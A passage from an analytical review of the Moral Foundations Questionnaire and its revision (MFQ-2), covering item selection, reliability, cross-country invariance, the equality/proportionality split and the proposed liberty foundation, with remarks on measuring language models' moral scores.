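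*Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (Iurino and Saucier, 2020) concluded that a 20-item short form was not invariant enough for comparisons between those countries. The full MFQ-1 failed all three levels of measurement invariance when Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran with the United States. Results can also differ within one country. *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples* (Davis, Rice and colleagues, 2016) found a weaker link between conservatism and the binding foundations among Black Americans than among White Americans.

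Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They tested the short form in 30 societies and found the same five factors in WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and in the rest, but the items' loadings differed between the two groups. Their result therefore supports the list of foundations but does not justify comparing the groups' average scores. Atari and colleagues add that dividing the world into two groups hides the differences within each.

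Some individual items also caused problems. One purity item concerned whether someone had acted in a way God would approve of, so it partly measured whether the respondent was religious. Another, about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural", was hard to translate for Iranian respondents.

### How Atari and colleagues built the MFQ-2

The new questionnaire has no relevance items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Atari and colleagues chose this format partly because survey researchers had pointed out problems with agree–disagree scales. Many statements are about feelings, such as "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country", because the theory treats moral judgments as quick and emotional.

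This format has drawbacks for steering research. Someone who doesn't care whether incomes are equal and someone who thinks equal incomes would be unjust can both answer 1, so the scale doesn't separate indifference from opposition. And a language model trained to deny having feelings may give the emotional items low ratings for reasons unrelated to morality.

Atari and colleagues started with 116 statements and cut them in four rounds:

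| Date | Respondents | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 494 in the US, 346 in India | 116 | 90 |
| September 2020 | 491 in the US, 380 in India, 100 in Iran | 90 | 71 |
| January 2021 | 515 in the US, 517 in Ecuador, 517 in China | 71 | 50, including one new item |
| May 2021 | 3,902 in 19 other countries | 50 | 36 |

In the first round, Atari and colleagues looked for items that nearly everyone endorsed or rejected, and for items with a loading below 0.4 on their own foundation. The item lists in their supplement show that this round also removed every reverse-worded statement, such as one about liking people who have little respect for authority. All 36 final items are worded in the same direction, so a person or model that answers 4 throughout scores 4 on every foundation.

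Atari and colleagues added Iran in the second round because the MFQ-1 had worked badly there, and Ecuador and China in the third because both are culturally distant from the United States and from each other. In the third round, the loyalty and authority items formed one cluster instead of two. The researchers still kept the two foundations separate, so the distinction rests partly on theory.

The fourth round surveyed about 205 people in each of 19 countries, including Japan, Nigeria, Peru and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, and removed 14 items that loaded on more than one foundation. Americans therefore helped select the items but were not included in the main test of whether scores are comparable across countries. The total of 25 populations also counts the five countries from the earlier rounds and Canada, which joined only for a later study of how the scores relate to other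 questionnaires. All respondents were able to complete a survey online, so the samples exclude many poorer and less educated people.

### Does the new model fit?

Atari and colleagues report a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.979 for the final 36 items in the combined sample from the 19 countries. They used exploratory structural equation modelling, which lets every item load on all six factors. The CFI for the same sample was 0.896 under confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter method that lets each item load only on its own factor.

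The results for individual countries are lower. In the supplement, Atari and colleagues report CFIs from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of about 0.86. They then allowed the errors of 21 pairs of items to correlate, which raised the average to 0.89. But they chose the pairs that would most improve the fit in the same data, so the higher average somewhat overstates the fit.

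Other measures of fit look better. The root mean square error of approximation, which adjusts the misfit for the model's complexity, was 0.07 or lower in every country, and values below 0.08 are conventionally acceptable. Atari and colleagues conclude that most measures indicate acceptable fit in most countries. That seems fair, but a CFI below 0.90 was one of the main complaints about the MFQ-1, and the MFQ-2's CFI is also below 0.90 in most of these countries.

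Seven of the 36 items load below 0.30 on their own factor, and four of those load more strongly on a different one. The purity factor mostly reflects attitudes to sex. Its strongest items concern chastity (0.84) and virginity until marriage (0.79), while the items on natural medicines, foul language and treating the body as a temple all load below 0.30. The loyalty factor mostly reflects patriotism. Three items about loyalty to one's country load between 0.70 and 0.83, but an item about loyalty within a sports team loads only 0.10 on loyalty, compared with 0.36 on authority.

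The score weights all six items equally. If steering raised a model's answers to the three patriotic items from 2 to 4 and changed nothing else, its loyalty score would rise by one point. A researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the model had also become more loyal to friends and colleagues.

### Reliability and comparisons between countries

Atari and colleagues gave both versions to 1,410 people, 82% of them American, which allows a direct comparison of reliability. For the 19 countries, they report omega, a measure similar to alpha that doesn't assume all items reflect the foundation equally well. The last column shows how many item intercepts differed between countries.

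| MFQ-2 scale | Alpha of the MFQ-1 scale it replaced | Alpha of the MFQ-2 scale | Average omega, 19 countries | Non-invariant intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.67 (fairness) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.67 (fairness) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 39.5% |

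Nearly all of the improvement in reliability is in care and the two foundations that replaced fairness. Loyalty and purity were already reliable in samples like this one, and rewriting their items made little difference. Some of the gain probably comes from repetition, since several care items are about compassion for people who suffer and several equality items are about equal incomes. People answer similar statements similarly, which raises alpha even if the scale covers less of the foundation.

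Purity is the least reliable scale outside the United States. Atari and colleagues report alphas from 0.65 in Japan and Saudi Arabia to 0.80 in New Zealand, with seven of the 19 countries below 0.70. Omega is higher, at 0.73 or above in every country.

Atari and colleagues tested invariance with the alignment method, which looks for a solution where most loadings and intercepts are nearly the same across countries and only a few differ a lot. By convention, comparisons are acceptable if at most 25% of these values differ. Each scale has 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries). About 28 differed for loyalty, just within the limit, and 45 differed for purity, well over it. They trace the purity problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those two countries account for only 10 of the 45.

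This weakens one of their most striking results, that people in countries culturally further from the United States scored higher on purity (r = 0.43), a much stronger link than for any other foundation. The direction may well be right, because average purity scores range from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. The exact size of the gap is less trustworthy, because some items seem easier to endorse in some countries for reasons other than concern about purity.

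The alignment method also misses habits that affect every answer equally, because it treats a shift in all of a scale's intercepts together as a real difference in concern. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, with scores from 2.27 to 3.14, while Egypt's averages ran from 3.56 to 4.42. Japanese respondents may care less about almost every kind of morality, or they may avoid the top of the scale. Steering a model to match a national average could therefore reproduce that country's habits in answering questionnaires along with its values.

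### Does the MFQ-2 predict other attitudes better?

The 1,410 people who took both versions came from six samples, and each sample also completed other questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, religiosity and authoritarianism. Atari and colleagues used the foundation scores to predict 30 outcomes from these questionnaires. On average, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1. The MFQ-2 still did better when the researchers left out proportionality, so its advantage doesn't come only from having a sixth scale.

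The choice of outcomes may have favored the new version. Atari and colleagues picked three questionnaires for each of the six MFQ-2 foundations, including one on support for redistributing income and one on rewarding merit. These two overlap heavily with the new equality and proportionality items, and the MFQ-1 has no separate scale for either foundation. All the outcomes were self-reported, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people behave.

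The same study shows how far the versions agree. Purity scores on the two versions correlate at 0.76, and loyalty and authority scores at 0.70 each, but care scores correlate at only 0.57. Some of the disagreement on care is noise. Dividing by the square root of the two alphas multiplied together gives an estimate without it,

0.57 / √(0.70 × 0.89) ≈ 0.72,

which is still well short of 1. The two care scales seem to measure somewhat different things. A steering method that raises care on the MFQ-1 may have a smaller effect on the MFQ-2, or none.

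Atari and colleagues also removed the purity item about God and argue that the link between purity and religiosity no longer depends on such wording. But purity still correlates with religiosity at 0.72, and its two strongest items concern chastity and virginity, which many religions encourage. A model steered toward high purity could simply be answering as a religious person would.

### The two groups of foundations outside the United States

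Combining the foundations into individualizing and binding scores assumes that the scores within each group correlate. Atari and colleagues tested this with exploratory graph analysis. The method links two foundations if they still correlate after controlling for all the others, then looks for clusters in the resulting network.

In MFQ-1 answers from 262,629 Americans on YourMorals.org, care and fairness formed one cluster, almost completely separate from the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. In MFQ-2 answers from 515 Americans, care and equality formed one cluster, and proportionality joined the three binding foundations in the other.

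In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster instead of dividing as they had in the United States. Atari and colleagues write that "four samples" had two clusters, but they name only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and those three plus the 16 make 19. Ireland and New Zealand divided the same way as the United States. In Peru, equality and purity formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed the second, which matches neither the theory nor the American pattern. Language alone doesn't explain the difference, since Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans also answered in English and their answers produced a single cluster in each country.

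A single cluster could partly be an artefact. All the items are worded in the same direction, so people who tend to choose high numbers score high on every foundation, which makes the foundations correlate more strongly. The samples were also much smaller than the American ones. But two clusters still appeared in Ireland and New Zealand, where the items were the same and the samples were similarly small. The contrast between individualizing and binding foundations therefore seems to describe Americans fairly well but may not describe people in many other countries. The six separate scores are therefore a better target for a researcher who wants a model to answer like a Nigerian or a Mexican.

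### Independent tests

In *Moral foundations theory: Validation and replication of the MFQ-2*, Zakharin and Bates (2023) gave the questionnaire to British and American participants. They confirmed the six-factor model but found that it fitted better with loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan, as in their earlier work on the MFQ-1. This agrees with the loadings from the 19 countries, where the patriotic items stood apart from the rest of the loyalty scale. A good fit also required both the individualizing and the binding group, which is consistent with the American network.

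A test in Türkiye supports the six factors but not the two groups. Researchers there analysed answers from a sample of 1,099 adults that matched the population in age and gender. The lenient model fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.990, although five items loaded more strongly on another foundation than on their own. The researchers had excluded 118 people with statistically unusual combinations of answers, which may have improved the fit.

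When the individualizing and binding foundations were modelled as two separate factors, the estimated correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 1.30. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the answers did not support treating the two as separate. Sorting the respondents by their scores did not separate them either. One group of 533 people scored high on all six foundations, another of 566 scored low on all six, and no group put care and equality ahead of the rest.

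The Turkish respondents also played two economic games, with real payouts for a few players drawn by lottery. In one, they chose how much to contribute to a shared pot, and in the other, they chose how much to give to a stranger. No MFQ-2 score correlated with either choice at more than 0.09, so each explained less than 1% of the variation in what people gave. A rival questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, predicted the choices somewhat better, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

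## Why was fairness split into equality and proportionality?

Some people think fairness means everyone should get the same, and others think it means people should get what they have earned. Atari and colleagues gave each view its own scale in the MFQ-2, and in their data a person's score on one scale poorly predicts their score on the other. The equality items are mostly about money, so that scale measures something narrower than equality in general.

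### Dividing a bonus

Suppose Ana and Ben share a $1,000 bonus for a project on which Ana worked 30 hours and Ben worked 10. Equality gives each of them $500. Proportionality gives Ana $750 and Ben $250, because she did three quarters of the work. For a bonus B and contributions a and b, Ana's two possible shares differ by

B·a/(a + b) − B/2 = B(a − b) / 2(a + b),

which is $250 here and zero when both work the same hours. The two principles conflict only when contributions differ. An item about treating people fairly that leaves contributions out can't show which principle a respondent holds.

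In their first round of testing, Atari and colleagues tried two statements about how to share a bonus. On the 1–5 scale, 494 Americans gave an average rating of 3.73 to the statement that the biggest contributors should get the most, and 2.11 to the statement that everyone should get the same amount. The averages for 346 Indians were 3.96 and 3.02. Neither statement reached the final questionnaire, but one of the final equality items involves much the same conflict. Respondents rate the statement that people working toward a common goal should share the rewards equally even if some worked harder.

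The money could also be divided by need. If Ben is supporting a sick child, someone might think he should get more than half. Atari and colleagues included several statements about need in their first pool of items and counted them under proportionality. They dropped all of them after the first round, so neither fairness scale in the MFQ-2 covers need.

### How the theory arrived at two foundations

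The idea that fair rewards depend on contributions is older than moral foundations theory. Equity theory, which the psychologist J. S. Adams developed in the 1960s, holds that people compare what they get out of an exchange (O) with what they put in (I), and then compare that ratio with other people's. An exchange between A and B seems fair when

O_A / I_A = O_B / I_B.

If Ana and Ben each get $500, Ana earns about $17 an hour and Ben earns $50. By Adams's account, this imbalance would probably make Ana angry and might make Ben feel guilty.

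Adams considered equal pay for unequal work unfair. Rai and Fiske (2011) treated equality as a separate principle. In Atari and colleagues' summary of Rai and Fiske's account, equality requires equal treatment, an equal say, equal opportunity, equal chances and identical shares, while proportionality requires rewards and punishments to match people's costs, contributions, effort, merit or guilt. On this view, friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and a firm that pays by results can both be fair.

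According to the encyclopedia article *Moral foundations theory*, economic conservatives complained that the five-foundation model missed their idea of fairness. Haidt at first recast the fairness foundation as mainly about proportionality. He did so in his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, in the same chapter where he proposed the liberty foundation. The MFQ-1 did not change, so for the next decade "fairness" meant different things in the book and the questionnaire.

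Atari and colleagues also draw on two later studies. Meindl and colleagues (2019) analysed a range of justice motives and views on redistribution, and found two separable beliefs about how to distribute resources. Equality was associated with a focus on society's well-being, and proportionality with a focus on power in society. Skurka and colleagues (2020) argued that proportionality should be added as a foundation because it was distinct from the original five, including fairness. The MFQ-2 therefore keeps Haidt's proportionality and makes equality a separate foundation. Atari and colleagues avoided the older term "equity" because many people now use it to mean equal outcomes across groups.

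In 2011, Graham and colleagues left open whether a single foundation underlies both equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. The paper introducing the MFQ-2 presents the split between equality and proportionality as a response to that question, but the split addresses a different one. The MFQ-2 can't settle the 2011 question because it has no item on equality of opportunity.

A concern also has to meet certain criteria to count as a foundation, such as appearing in many cultures and provoking quick emotional reactions. Atari and colleagues argue that equality and proportionality both qualify. They cite evidence that children show both concerns at a young age, that people react emotionally when someone violates either, and that other primates show something similar. They also cite evidence that people divide things equally in some situations and proportionally in others. Two foundations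 would produce this pattern, but so could a single concern for fairness if people apply different rules to different cases. Correlations between people's scores are therefore a better test of whether the two are separate foundations.

### How separate are the two scales?

If both scales measured one concern for fairness, people with high equality scores would usually also have high proportionality scores. Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 across the 19 countries in their main study, with a range from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Among the 1,410 mostly American respondents who took both versions of the questionnaire, the correlation was 0.02.

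A correlation of 0.21 means that one score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Measurement error explains little of why the correlation is weak, since correcting for it raises the figure only to about 0.24.

Scores on the equality and proportionality scales don't have the strong negative correlation they would have if the scales measured opposite views. Someone can want hard workers to earn more and still want smaller gaps between rich and poor.

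Equality and proportionality also relate differently to gender and religiosity. Women scored higher than men on equality and lower on proportionality. When Atari and colleagues used all six foundations to predict religiosity, equality had a positive coefficient (0.12) and proportionality a negative one (−0.43).

Atari and colleagues removed items that loaded on more than one foundation, which probably made the scales look more separate than they otherwise would have. Respondents' tendency to choose high numbers throughout makes the scales look less separate. The correlations show that researchers can measure equality and proportionality separately, but a questionnaire alone can't show whether the mind has a separate foundation for each.

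Atari and colleagues also report that the two concerns are more independent in countries culturally closer to the United States. The evidence is weak. The estimated correlation is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Only 14 of the 19 countries had a score for cultural distance, and those 14 include neither Belgium nor the United Arab Emirates, the two extreme cases.

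### What the MFQ-1's fairness scale was measuring

Comparing the scores of respondents who took both versions shows which kind of fairness the MFQ-1 measured. The table gives each MFQ-1 scale's correlation with the new equality and proportionality scales, and its standardized coefficient when Atari and colleagues held the other four MFQ-1 scores constant.

| MFQ-1 scale | Equality, correlation | Equality, coefficient | Proportionality, correlation | Proportionality, coefficient |
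|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Authority | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Purity | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

MFQ-1 fairness correlates more strongly with equality than with proportionality, but not strongly with either. Even after correcting for measurement error, the correlations are only about 0.43 with equality and 0.28 with proportionality. MFQ-1 fairness correlates more strongly with the new care scale (0.45) than with either of the scales that replaced it.

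Of the MFQ-1 scales, authority best predicts proportionality. This may be because people who value order also want effort and misconduct to have consequences. It may also be because one item on the proportionality scale, about being happy when people get recognition for their merits, loads more strongly on authority (0.40) than on proportionality (0.27).

In the first round of testing, Atari and colleagues found that MFQ-1 fairness scores among the 494 Americans correlated at 0.47 with getting upset about income inequality, at 0.46 with support for free basic services such as health care, and at 0.43 with giving people resources according to their needs. The scores did not correlate at all (0.00) with the view that harder-working people should end up with more money. For the two statements about dividing a bonus, the correlations were −0.01 (more for the biggest contributors) and 0.12 (equal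 shares). An American's MFQ-1 fairness score would therefore have been little help in predicting how that person would divide the money between Ana and Ben.

The economic conservatives who complained to Haidt therefore had a point. Liberals score higher on fairness on a scale that mostly covers the kinds of fairness they favour. One item is the statement that it is morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. If steering raises a language model's MFQ-1 fairness score, that is no evidence that the model now gives more weight to merit.

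### How the two concerns relate to politics

In the 19-country study, respondents placed themselves on a 10-point scale from left to right. Atari and colleagues predicted this placement, P, from all six foundation scores at once:

P = c + b₁(care) + b₂(equality) + … + b₆(purity) + error,

where c is a separate starting point for each country. A positive coefficient means that people with higher scores on that foundation placed themselves further right. The last column multiplies each coefficient by the average standard deviation of the scale within the 19 countries, which makes the sizes easier to compare.

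| Foundation | Coefficient | Standard error | Shift in P for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.25 | 0.070 | −0.19 |
| Equality | −0.57 | 0.048 | −0.53 |
| Proportionality | +0.30 | 0.075 | +0.20 |
| Loyalty | +0.24 | 0.075 | +0.20 |
| Authority | +0.55 | 0.087 | +0.41 |
| Purity | +0.13 | 0.063 | +0.10 |

These are partial coefficients. The figure for equality means that if two people from the same country have the same scores on the other five foundations, the one who scores a point higher on equality will on average be 0.57 points further left. It does not measure the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative.

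The difference matters most for foundations that rise and fall together. Suppose people who score one point higher on purity also tend to score half a point higher on authority. If these were the only two foundations, each extra point of purity would go with a shift to the right of

0.13 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41,

even though the purity coefficient is only 0.13. A small partial coefficient for purity is therefore compatible with a large difference in purity between left and right.

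Equality has the strongest link to politics of the six foundations, and proportionality is linked in the opposite direction. Liberals and conservatives therefore each score higher on one kind of fairness, and on a single fairness scale these differences would partly cancel out. This may be one reason why political differences on the MFQ-1's fairness scale were small, along with the scale's low reliability.

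Straight lines don't describe these relationships completely. Atari and colleagues also predicted each foundation from P and P², without controlling for the other foundations. For care, loyalty and authority the squared term made no detectable difference, and for purity it was weak. The estimates for the two kinds of fairness were

equality = constant − 0.06P + 0.02P²

proportionality = constant + 0.05P − 0.006P².

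The exact shape depends on where zero lies on the political scale. If zero is the midpoint, equality scores are lowest about 1.5 points to the right of centre. People at the far left score about 0.7 points above that minimum, and people at the far right about 0.2 points above it. Atari and colleagues call this a U shape, which seems right, although scores rise much more on the left.

They describe proportionality as an upside-down U. With zero at the midpoint, though, the curve peaks about 4.2 points to the right of centre, and the scale ends at 4.5. Proportionality would then rise from left to right and level off near the far right, with hardly any decline. The turning points are approximate because the coefficients are rounded.

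### Does proportionality belong with the binding foundations?

In the network that Atari and colleagues found among Americans, proportionality was grouped with the binding foundations, while equality remained grouped with care. Some researchers have since adopted this grouping as part of the theory. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, count proportionality as a binding foundation, but their data from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana gave only weak support for dividing the foundations into two groups at all.

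Proportionality doesn't clearly fit the definition of the binding foundations. Ana's claim to $750 is an individual's claim against a colleague, which seems individualizing. But a group that pays idle members as much as hard-working ones may soon have few hard-working members left, so proportional rewards also help groups survive. In the American network, people who endorse proportionality also tend to endorse the binding foundations, but the network doesn't show whether they have individual claims or group survival in mind.

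In *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, an essay for the UK World Values Survey, Atari and Haidt emphasize the political divide less. They write that proportionality "bridges" the moral networks of liberals and conservatives, because both sides value merit and effort.

This description can be true even though proportionality belongs to the binding cluster, because the clustering method puts each foundation in exactly one group, even if it has links to both. The national averages also suggest that most people value proportionality. In all 19 countries, respondents scored higher on it than on equality on average, with gaps ranging from 0.57 points in Switzerland to 1.24 in Nigeria. But some of that gap probably comes from the items, since it is easier to agree that a raise should reflect effort than that everyone should earn the same.

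Proportionality could connect two clusters of scores without being a value that liberals and conservatives share. Its link to politics is modest, though, since people who score one standard deviation higher on it place themselves only about 0.2 points further right on a 10-point scale. That supports the claim that both sides value merit, but it doesn't show that they agree about who has earned what, which is a common source of arguments about merit.

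### Does the equality scale measure economic policy views?

Atari and colleagues define equality as covering both treatment and outcomes, but their six equality items are narrower. Four mention money or income, one mentions resources, and one concerns sharing the rewards of joint work. None is about courts, voting, discrimination or opportunity. The items clearly cover only one of the five things that equality requires in Rai and Fiske's account, which is identical shares.

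Some of the items are not obviously moral judgments either. "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" is a prediction about the effects of equal incomes. A libertarian could agree with it and still think it would be wrong to make incomes equal. An egalitarian could think equal incomes would be just but would solve few other problems.

The equality scale became narrow as Atari and colleagues selected items. The first pool included statements about equal opportunities, parents who favour one child, and dividing a reward equally between children. In the second round, equal opportunities received average ratings of 4.19 in the United States, 4.11 in India and 4.02 in Iran. An item that nearly everyone endorses does little to tell people apart, so dropping it was a reasonable statistical decision. The three items about equal incomes that were kept averaged only about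 2.5 in the United States. The final scale therefore measures a disputed form of equality and leaves out forms that most people accept, so someone with a low score may still believe strongly in equal opportunity.

The correlations with other questionnaires also suggest that the scale is largely about economics. Atari and colleagues report these correlations for equality and care, from samples that averaged 235 people:

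| Other measure | Equality | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Support for redistributing income | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Left-wing authoritarianism | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Social justice and equality as personal values | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Social dominance orientation | −0.18 | −0.36 |

Equality scores correlate about twice as strongly with support for redistribution as with valuing social justice and equality in general. Care scores predict both those general values and opposition to some groups dominating others better than equality scores do. Atari and colleagues write that people with high equality scores have "substantially less desire" for such domination, but a correlation of −0.18 is weak support for that claim.

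Left-wing authoritarianism is hostility toward established hierarchies and a willingness to use force or censorship against them. One item used to measure it is about putting today's most privileged people at the very bottom, which would replace one hierarchy with another. Atari and colleagues think the correlation of 0.58 suggests that left-wing authoritarianism is partly an intense egalitarianism, like that of the French and Bolshevik revolutions. It could also mean that some people agree with the equality items because they resent the rich. Both large correlations stay the same when Atari and colleagues control for the other five foundations, so neither is a by-product of care or loyalty.

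These correlations don't prove that the scale measures policy views instead of moral concern. A person who thinks large inequalities are wrong has good reason to support redistribution, so any valid measure of that belief should correlate with support for redistribution. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about 0.68, which still leaves more than half of the variation in equality scores unexplained by views on redistribution.

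Atari and colleagues say they avoided items with a particular political tone, partly because critics had found such items in the MFQ-1's fairness scale. They also say they checked that each scale kept its breadth as they removed items. The equality items don't mention parties, taxes or government, while the redistribution questionnaire covers raising taxes directly. But in many countries the left and right disagree about equal income even when nobody mentions taxes, and Atari and colleagues kept no item about equal treatment despite their check for breadth.

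A stronger defence comes from their data. Scores on equality and proportionality are positively correlated in most of the 19 countries, and the correlation is close to zero among Americans. It would be negative if the two were just the left-wing and right-wing positions on economic policy. Respondents' habit of choosing high numbers could hide a small negative relationship, but probably not a large one. More religious people also tend to score higher on equality when the other foundations are held constant, which is hard to explain if the scale only measures left-wing politics.

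The scale most plausibly measures a real moral concern about economic inequality, for which "equality" is too broad a name. If steering lowers a model's equality score, the model may have become more tolerant of unequal incomes. The score doesn't measure whether the model would also accept a court that treated rich and poor defendants differently.

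## Is liberty a moral foundation?

Liberty is a good candidate for a moral foundation if it means hostility toward people who dominate others. The case is weaker for economic liberty, the freedom to earn and keep wealth, which most sharply separates American libertarians from liberals. Almost all the questionnaire evidence comes from the United States, and whether liberals or conservatives appear to value liberty more depends on which existing measure is used.

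### Where the proposal came from

Liberty entered the theory after the economic conservatives' complaint about fairness and an objection from libertarians that the theory left out the value they cared about most. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), including Haidt and Graham, wrote a set of liberty items in response to the libertarians, as they describe in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*.

People with either complaint will probably oppose high taxes on the rich, but they may disagree about inheritance. An heir has done nothing to earn the money, so proportionality gives no reason to leave it with her. A libertarian would answer that her parents had a right to give their money to anyone they liked.

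Iyer and colleagues were interested in what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Positive liberty also requires the means to act, such as education, health care and financial security. Someone with no savings has the negative liberty to start a business but little positive liberty to do so. Libertarians kept to negative liberty, while the American left increasingly adopted positive liberty from the late nineteenth century onward.

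### How libertarians scored

The participants were visitors to YourMorals.org between 2007 and 2011 who had grown up in the United States. Of the 157,804 participants, 11,994 chose "libertarian" as their political identity. About 80% of the libertarians were men. On a 7-point scale, the libertarians rated themselves slightly more conservative than conservatives did on economic issues (6.10 against 5.93) and far more liberal on social issues (2.49 against 5.16).

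Visitors chose which surveys to take, so the samples differ in size. The MFQ-1 scores come from 8,539 libertarians, 64,109 liberals and 13,537 conservatives, and the liberty scores from 525, 2,181 and 573 respectively. The 11 liberty items were written in the style of the MFQ-1, and the answers to nine of them fell into two groups. Six were about economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth as they like. Three were about lifestyle liberty, including the statement that "Everyone should be free to do as they choose" if they respect the equal freedom of others.

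| Scale (0–5) | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |

Libertarians scored much like liberals on the binding foundations, much like conservatives on fairness, and lowest of the three groups on care. The pattern was similar when Iyer and colleagues analyzed men and women separately, so the large share of men doesn't explain it.

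Libertarians seem closer to liberals than to conservatives when liberty is left out, but about equally far from both when it is included. On the five MFQ-1 foundations, the straight-line distance from the libertarian average is 1.17 points to the liberal average and 2.22 to the conservative one. With both liberty scales added, the distances are 2.35 and 2.45. These figures give every scale the same weight, but economic liberty makes such a large difference that most reasonable weights would give a similar result.

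Libertarians score 2.56 standard deviations higher than liberals on economic liberty. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen libertarian will score higher than a randomly chosen liberal about 96% of the time. The researchers wrote the items to capture what libertarians said they valued, so a large gap is unsurprising. A gap this large may also mean that the economic items are close to being questions about people's politics.

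Iyer and colleagues therefore also grouped 3,094 people by their scores, ignoring their political labels. One of the three clusters had the highest scores on both kinds of liberty and the lowest on all five foundations, and 60% of its members called themselves libertarians. The profile thus appears even when labels are ignored, but the percentages for the other clusters imply that only about half of the self-described libertarians were in this cluster.

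### One kind of liberty or two?

The two kinds of liberty correlated at only 0.27. Liberals scored higher than conservatives on lifestyle liberty, and conservatives scored much higher than liberals on economic liberty. If a researcher combined them into one scale, with economic items making up a share w of the total, the conservatives' lead over liberals would be

1.56w − 0.38(1 − w).

The difference between conservatives and liberals is zero when w, the share of economic items, is about 0.2, and liberals would lead if the share were lower. With the nine items that Iyer and colleagues kept, two thirds of which are economic, conservatives would lead by about 0.9 points. The claim that conservatives value liberty more than liberals do could therefore be true or false depending on which items the researcher wrote.

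Economic liberty also seems to measure something besides valuing freedom. In a smaller analysis of 374 people who had answered several questionnaires about morals and values, lifestyle liberty loaded mainly on a factor for liberty values (0.76), together with valuing independent thought and action. Economic liberty also loaded on this factor (0.57), but slightly more strongly, and negatively, on a factor for concern about others (−0.62). A high economic liberty score could come from valuing freedom, feeling little obligation to help strangers, or both. Only 72 of the 374 people were libertarians, so the exact loadings are uncertain.

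### Who is the oppressor?

In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt called the foundation liberty/oppression and emphasized oppression. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* reproduces the theorists' short description of the foundation as resentment toward people who dominate others and restrict their freedom. Hatred of bullies brings their victims together to resist, which often puts liberty in conflict with respect for authority.

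On Haidt's account, left and right share this resentment but direct it at different oppressors. The left sees corporations and the rich dominating workers, the poor and minorities, while the right sees a government that taxes people, regulates their businesses and tells them how to live. After recasting fairness as mainly proportionality, Haidt moved some of the concern for equality to liberty, explaining the demand for political equality partly as a refusal to be ruled by the powerful.

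Iyer and colleagues suggest that libertarians may value liberty for its own sake, while liberals may value it because it improves people's lives and social conservatives because it gives them an argument against redistribution. They did not test this interpretation.

To test Haidt's account, a researcher would need to keep the restriction the same and change who imposes it. Respondents might judge the same ban on criticizing the authorities online when an employer, a government agency or a church imposes it. If Haidt is right, liberals and conservatives should be about equally angry on average, but at different culprits. The economic liberty items can't show this, because people who resent their boss more than the tax office have little reason to agree with those items.

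### The vignettes and other measures

The Moral Foundations Vignettes include a set for liberty, in which someone with power over another person takes away that person's choices, as when a man forces his wife to change her religion. While testing the vignettes, the researchers noticed that people tended to see harm by a superior as a violation of liberty and harm by a subordinate as a violation of authority. This fits the idea that the two foundations oppose each other.

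In a sample of 416 Americans who passed attention checks, 11 of the 17 liberty vignettes formed their own factor, and no vignette for another foundation loaded on it. This is evidence against treating liberty as just a form of care or fairness, even though people with high MFQ-1 fairness scores also judged the liberty violations more harshly. But the factor was narrow, because the vignettes that loaded strongly on it were all about parents coercing children or men coercing their wives or girlfriends. Vignettes about bosses and teachers did not load strongly, although bosses are among the oppressors the left is said to resent.

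More conservative respondents condemned the liberty violations slightly less (a correlation of −0.14), the opposite of what one would expect from the economic liberty items. The two instruments have little in common besides the word "liberty". A person could think that a husband has no right to choose his wife's religion and that the state should take most of a billionaire's income.

The master's thesis *Two Concepts of Illiberty* (Syed, 2025) reuses the division between economic and lifestyle liberty, but applies it to libertarianism, which it treats as a political orientation alongside left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. A large database of photographs later built for moral psychology has ratings for the five original foundations but none for liberty.

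These differences carry over to studies of language models. Rating domestic coercion as very wrong is quite different from agreeing with the economic liberty items, but a researcher could report either result as a high liberty score.

### Liberty and the five criteria

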